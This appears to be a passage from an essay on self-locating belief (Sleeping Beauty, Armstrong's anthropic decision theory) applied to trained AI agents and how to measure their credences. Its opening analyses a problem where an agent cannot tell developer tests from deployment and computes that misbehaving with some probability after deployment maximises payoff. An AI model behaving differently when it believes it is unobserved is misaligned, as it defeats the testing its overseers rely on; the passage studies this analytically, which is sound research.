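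*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, published in February 2026, measures how well practical methods do on 61 problems. In one group, an AI agent cannot tell whether its developers are testing it in a simulation or have deployed it. In the simplest example, the developers run up to two tests, each with probability 4/5, and deploy the agent only if it passes. Misbehaving in a test ends the game with a payoff of 0. After deployment, the agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well.

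If g is the agent's probability of behaving well, its expected payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g).

By an original calculation, this peaks at 2.43, when g = 0.55. Always misbehaving is also a first-order optimum, with a value of 2.00, but gradient training would reach it only if g started below about 0.02.

The next table compares some of the methods across all 61 problems. Gurobi is a commercial solver that is guaranteed to find the best policy if it finishes. AMSGrad is a form of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Regret matching favours actions in proportion to how much better they would have done than the agent's past policies. Its "plus" version resets negative totals to zero.

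| Method | Problems where it converged | Problems where it had the best payoff, including ties |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching plus | 90.2% | 70.5% |

In the problems reported in detail, whenever Gurobi finished and could confirm the best policy, the other methods had found it too. The differences were larger on harder problems. On a random problem with about 42,000 decision-tree nodes, gradient descent reached a payoff of 0.55 and regret matching plus reached 0.65, while Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when its time ran out. The paper also gives an example in which gradient descent and regret matching both end at a policy arbitrarily far below the best. These methods can therefore settle on poor equilibria, though this seems to reduce payoffs little on small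 problems, and the choice of algorithm can change the behaviour an agent learns from the same rewards.

Even when training succeeds, the agent's rewarded behaviour doesn't determine its credence, because different credences can produce the same behaviour when paired with different decision rules. Rewarded forecasts don't determine it either. For example, an agent that uses evidential decision theory and has a credence of 1/2 does best to announce 1/3 if its penalties are summed over repeated episodes.

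### Deciding without a credence

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) observes that Beauty's actions are not enough to determine her credence and her decision theory separately. He takes the failure of Dutch books to decide between SIA and SSA as strong evidence that probability is the wrong tool here. He thinks Beauty can decide what to do without a self-locating credence, and his theory uses only the ordinary probability of the coin, her values and the fact that her copies decide alike.

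Armstrong's main example is a coupon that pays £1 on Tails, which Beauty can buy for £x at each awakening. If she wants to maximise total profit, her expected gain is

(1/2) × 2(1 − x) − (1/2)x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should pay up to £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies, her expected gain is (1/2)(1 − x) − (1/2)x = 1/2 − x, and she should pay only up to £1/2, as a halfer would. The difference comes from what she values, and she needs no view about the probability of Heads on waking.

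The price changes again if the average includes other people. If Beauty also cares about one bystander, she will pay at most £4/7. With ten bystanders her limit is about £0.647, and it approaches £2/3 as their number grows. These prices equal the credences in Tails that a network learns from full-episode averages when every episode also contains one, ten or very many recognisable steps. The arithmetic is the same because bystanders in Armstrong's theory increase the number of people over which welfare is averaged, just as the extra steps in training increase the number of steps over which loss is averaged.

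Selfish copies are more complicated because selfishness has more than one meaning. Suppose either Sleeping Beauty or Snow White wakes on Heads, and both wake on Tails. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she ignores the Heads worlds in which only Snow White exists, and she will pay up to £2/3. If she identifies with whichever psychologically identical person exists on Heads, she will pay at most £1/2.

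For agents that are not identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the joint decisions two agents can make. A linking is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. "We will decide alike" is self-confirming for identical copies, but "we will decide differently" is not, because both copies would act on it in the same way. An agent following anthropic decision theory accepts self-confirming linkings with any agent that would do the same, then maximises its expected utility using the coin's ordinary probabilities.

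A causal decision theorist can object that this assumes evidential reasoning, since her choice does not cause her copy's choice. Armstrong replies that even she would want her future copies to follow the rule. He also presents the theory as a way to secure certain gains, not as the ideal account of rational choice.

The theory describes reward training well. The developer's choice between a sum and an average plays the role of Beauty's values, and the frequencies in the training episodes play the role of the coin's ordinary probability. We can predict which policy earns the most reward without knowing the network's credence. But the credence matters for predicting the network's choices in a new problem, where no reward has shaped them.

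In principle, we could then find the credence in two steps. The first is to identify the agent's decision rule with the Three Awakenings game, which has no coin, so halfers and thirders agree about all the probabilities. An evidential reasoner presses Left for $200, whereas a causal reasoner presses Right. The second step is to offer a single bet that depends on the rule. Among causal reasoners, only a halfer accepts a bet that pays 11 on Heads and costs 10 at each Tails awakening. Among evidential reasoners, only a thirder accepts a bet that costs 15 on Heads and pays 5 at each Tails awakening. This procedure (an original suggestion) works only if the agent follows the same rule in both problems and has not trained on rewards from either, because rewards would teach it the profitable choice whatever it believed.

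### Forecasts and stated verdicts

The simplest way to measure a credence is to read the probability the network gives to Heads at the trained input. This gives an exact number, while a bet shows only whether the credence is above or below some threshold. The derivations predict this number, so it is the right measurement for testing them.

A forecast is rewarded behaviour too. But a small network that only forecasts one coin has no separate beliefs for its output to misrepresent, so it seems reasonable to call the output its credence. This is harder to justify for a system that also bets, plans and answers questions. If it forecasts 1/3 at the trained input but bets as if the probability were 1/2, the forecast may be an isolated habit that plays no part in its other decisions, whereas Beauty's credence is supposed to guide everything she does when she wakes.

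One could also describe the Sleeping Beauty problem to a language model and ask for the answer, but this is much weaker evidence. The model's training data probably includes many philosophers' writings on the problem, most of them by thirders if Ackermans is right about the published positions, so an answer of "1/3" may only repeat them. Later training on people's preferences could also change how confidently the model favors one answer. Moreover, the question is about what Beauty should believe, whereas the derivations concern the model's own forecast when its input doesn't reveal where in the episodes it occurs. A model trained on Beauty's episodes with averaged losses could forecast 1/2 for such an input and still explain, when asked, why thirders are right.

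No published study appears to have compared a model's stated verdict with its forecast after training of this kind. Some simple checks would help show whether a model is reasoning or repeating a memorized answer. If Tails leads to five awakenings, a thirder should answer 1/6, so a model that still answers 1/3 is probably repeating. Asking how likely Beauty should think Heads is once she learns that it is Monday would distinguish a Lewisian halfer, who answers 2/3, from a double halfer, who stays at 1/2.

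A harder test is to use a different story that has the structure of Beauty's experiment but none of its familiar vocabulary. Conitzer's lecture slides give two examples. In one, a car takes over when its driver makes a major error and keeps no record of having done so. Good drivers make one such error and bad drivers make two. In the other, roadside sensors neither communicate nor remember, and a bird typically sets off a sensor once and a deer twice. The question should specify a single driver or animal, with both types equally likely, because a halfer like Bostrom would also answer close to 1/3 if the story involved many. If a model answers 1/3 for Beauty and 1/2 for the bird, its answer about Beauty is poor evidence of how it handles self-locating uncertainty in general.
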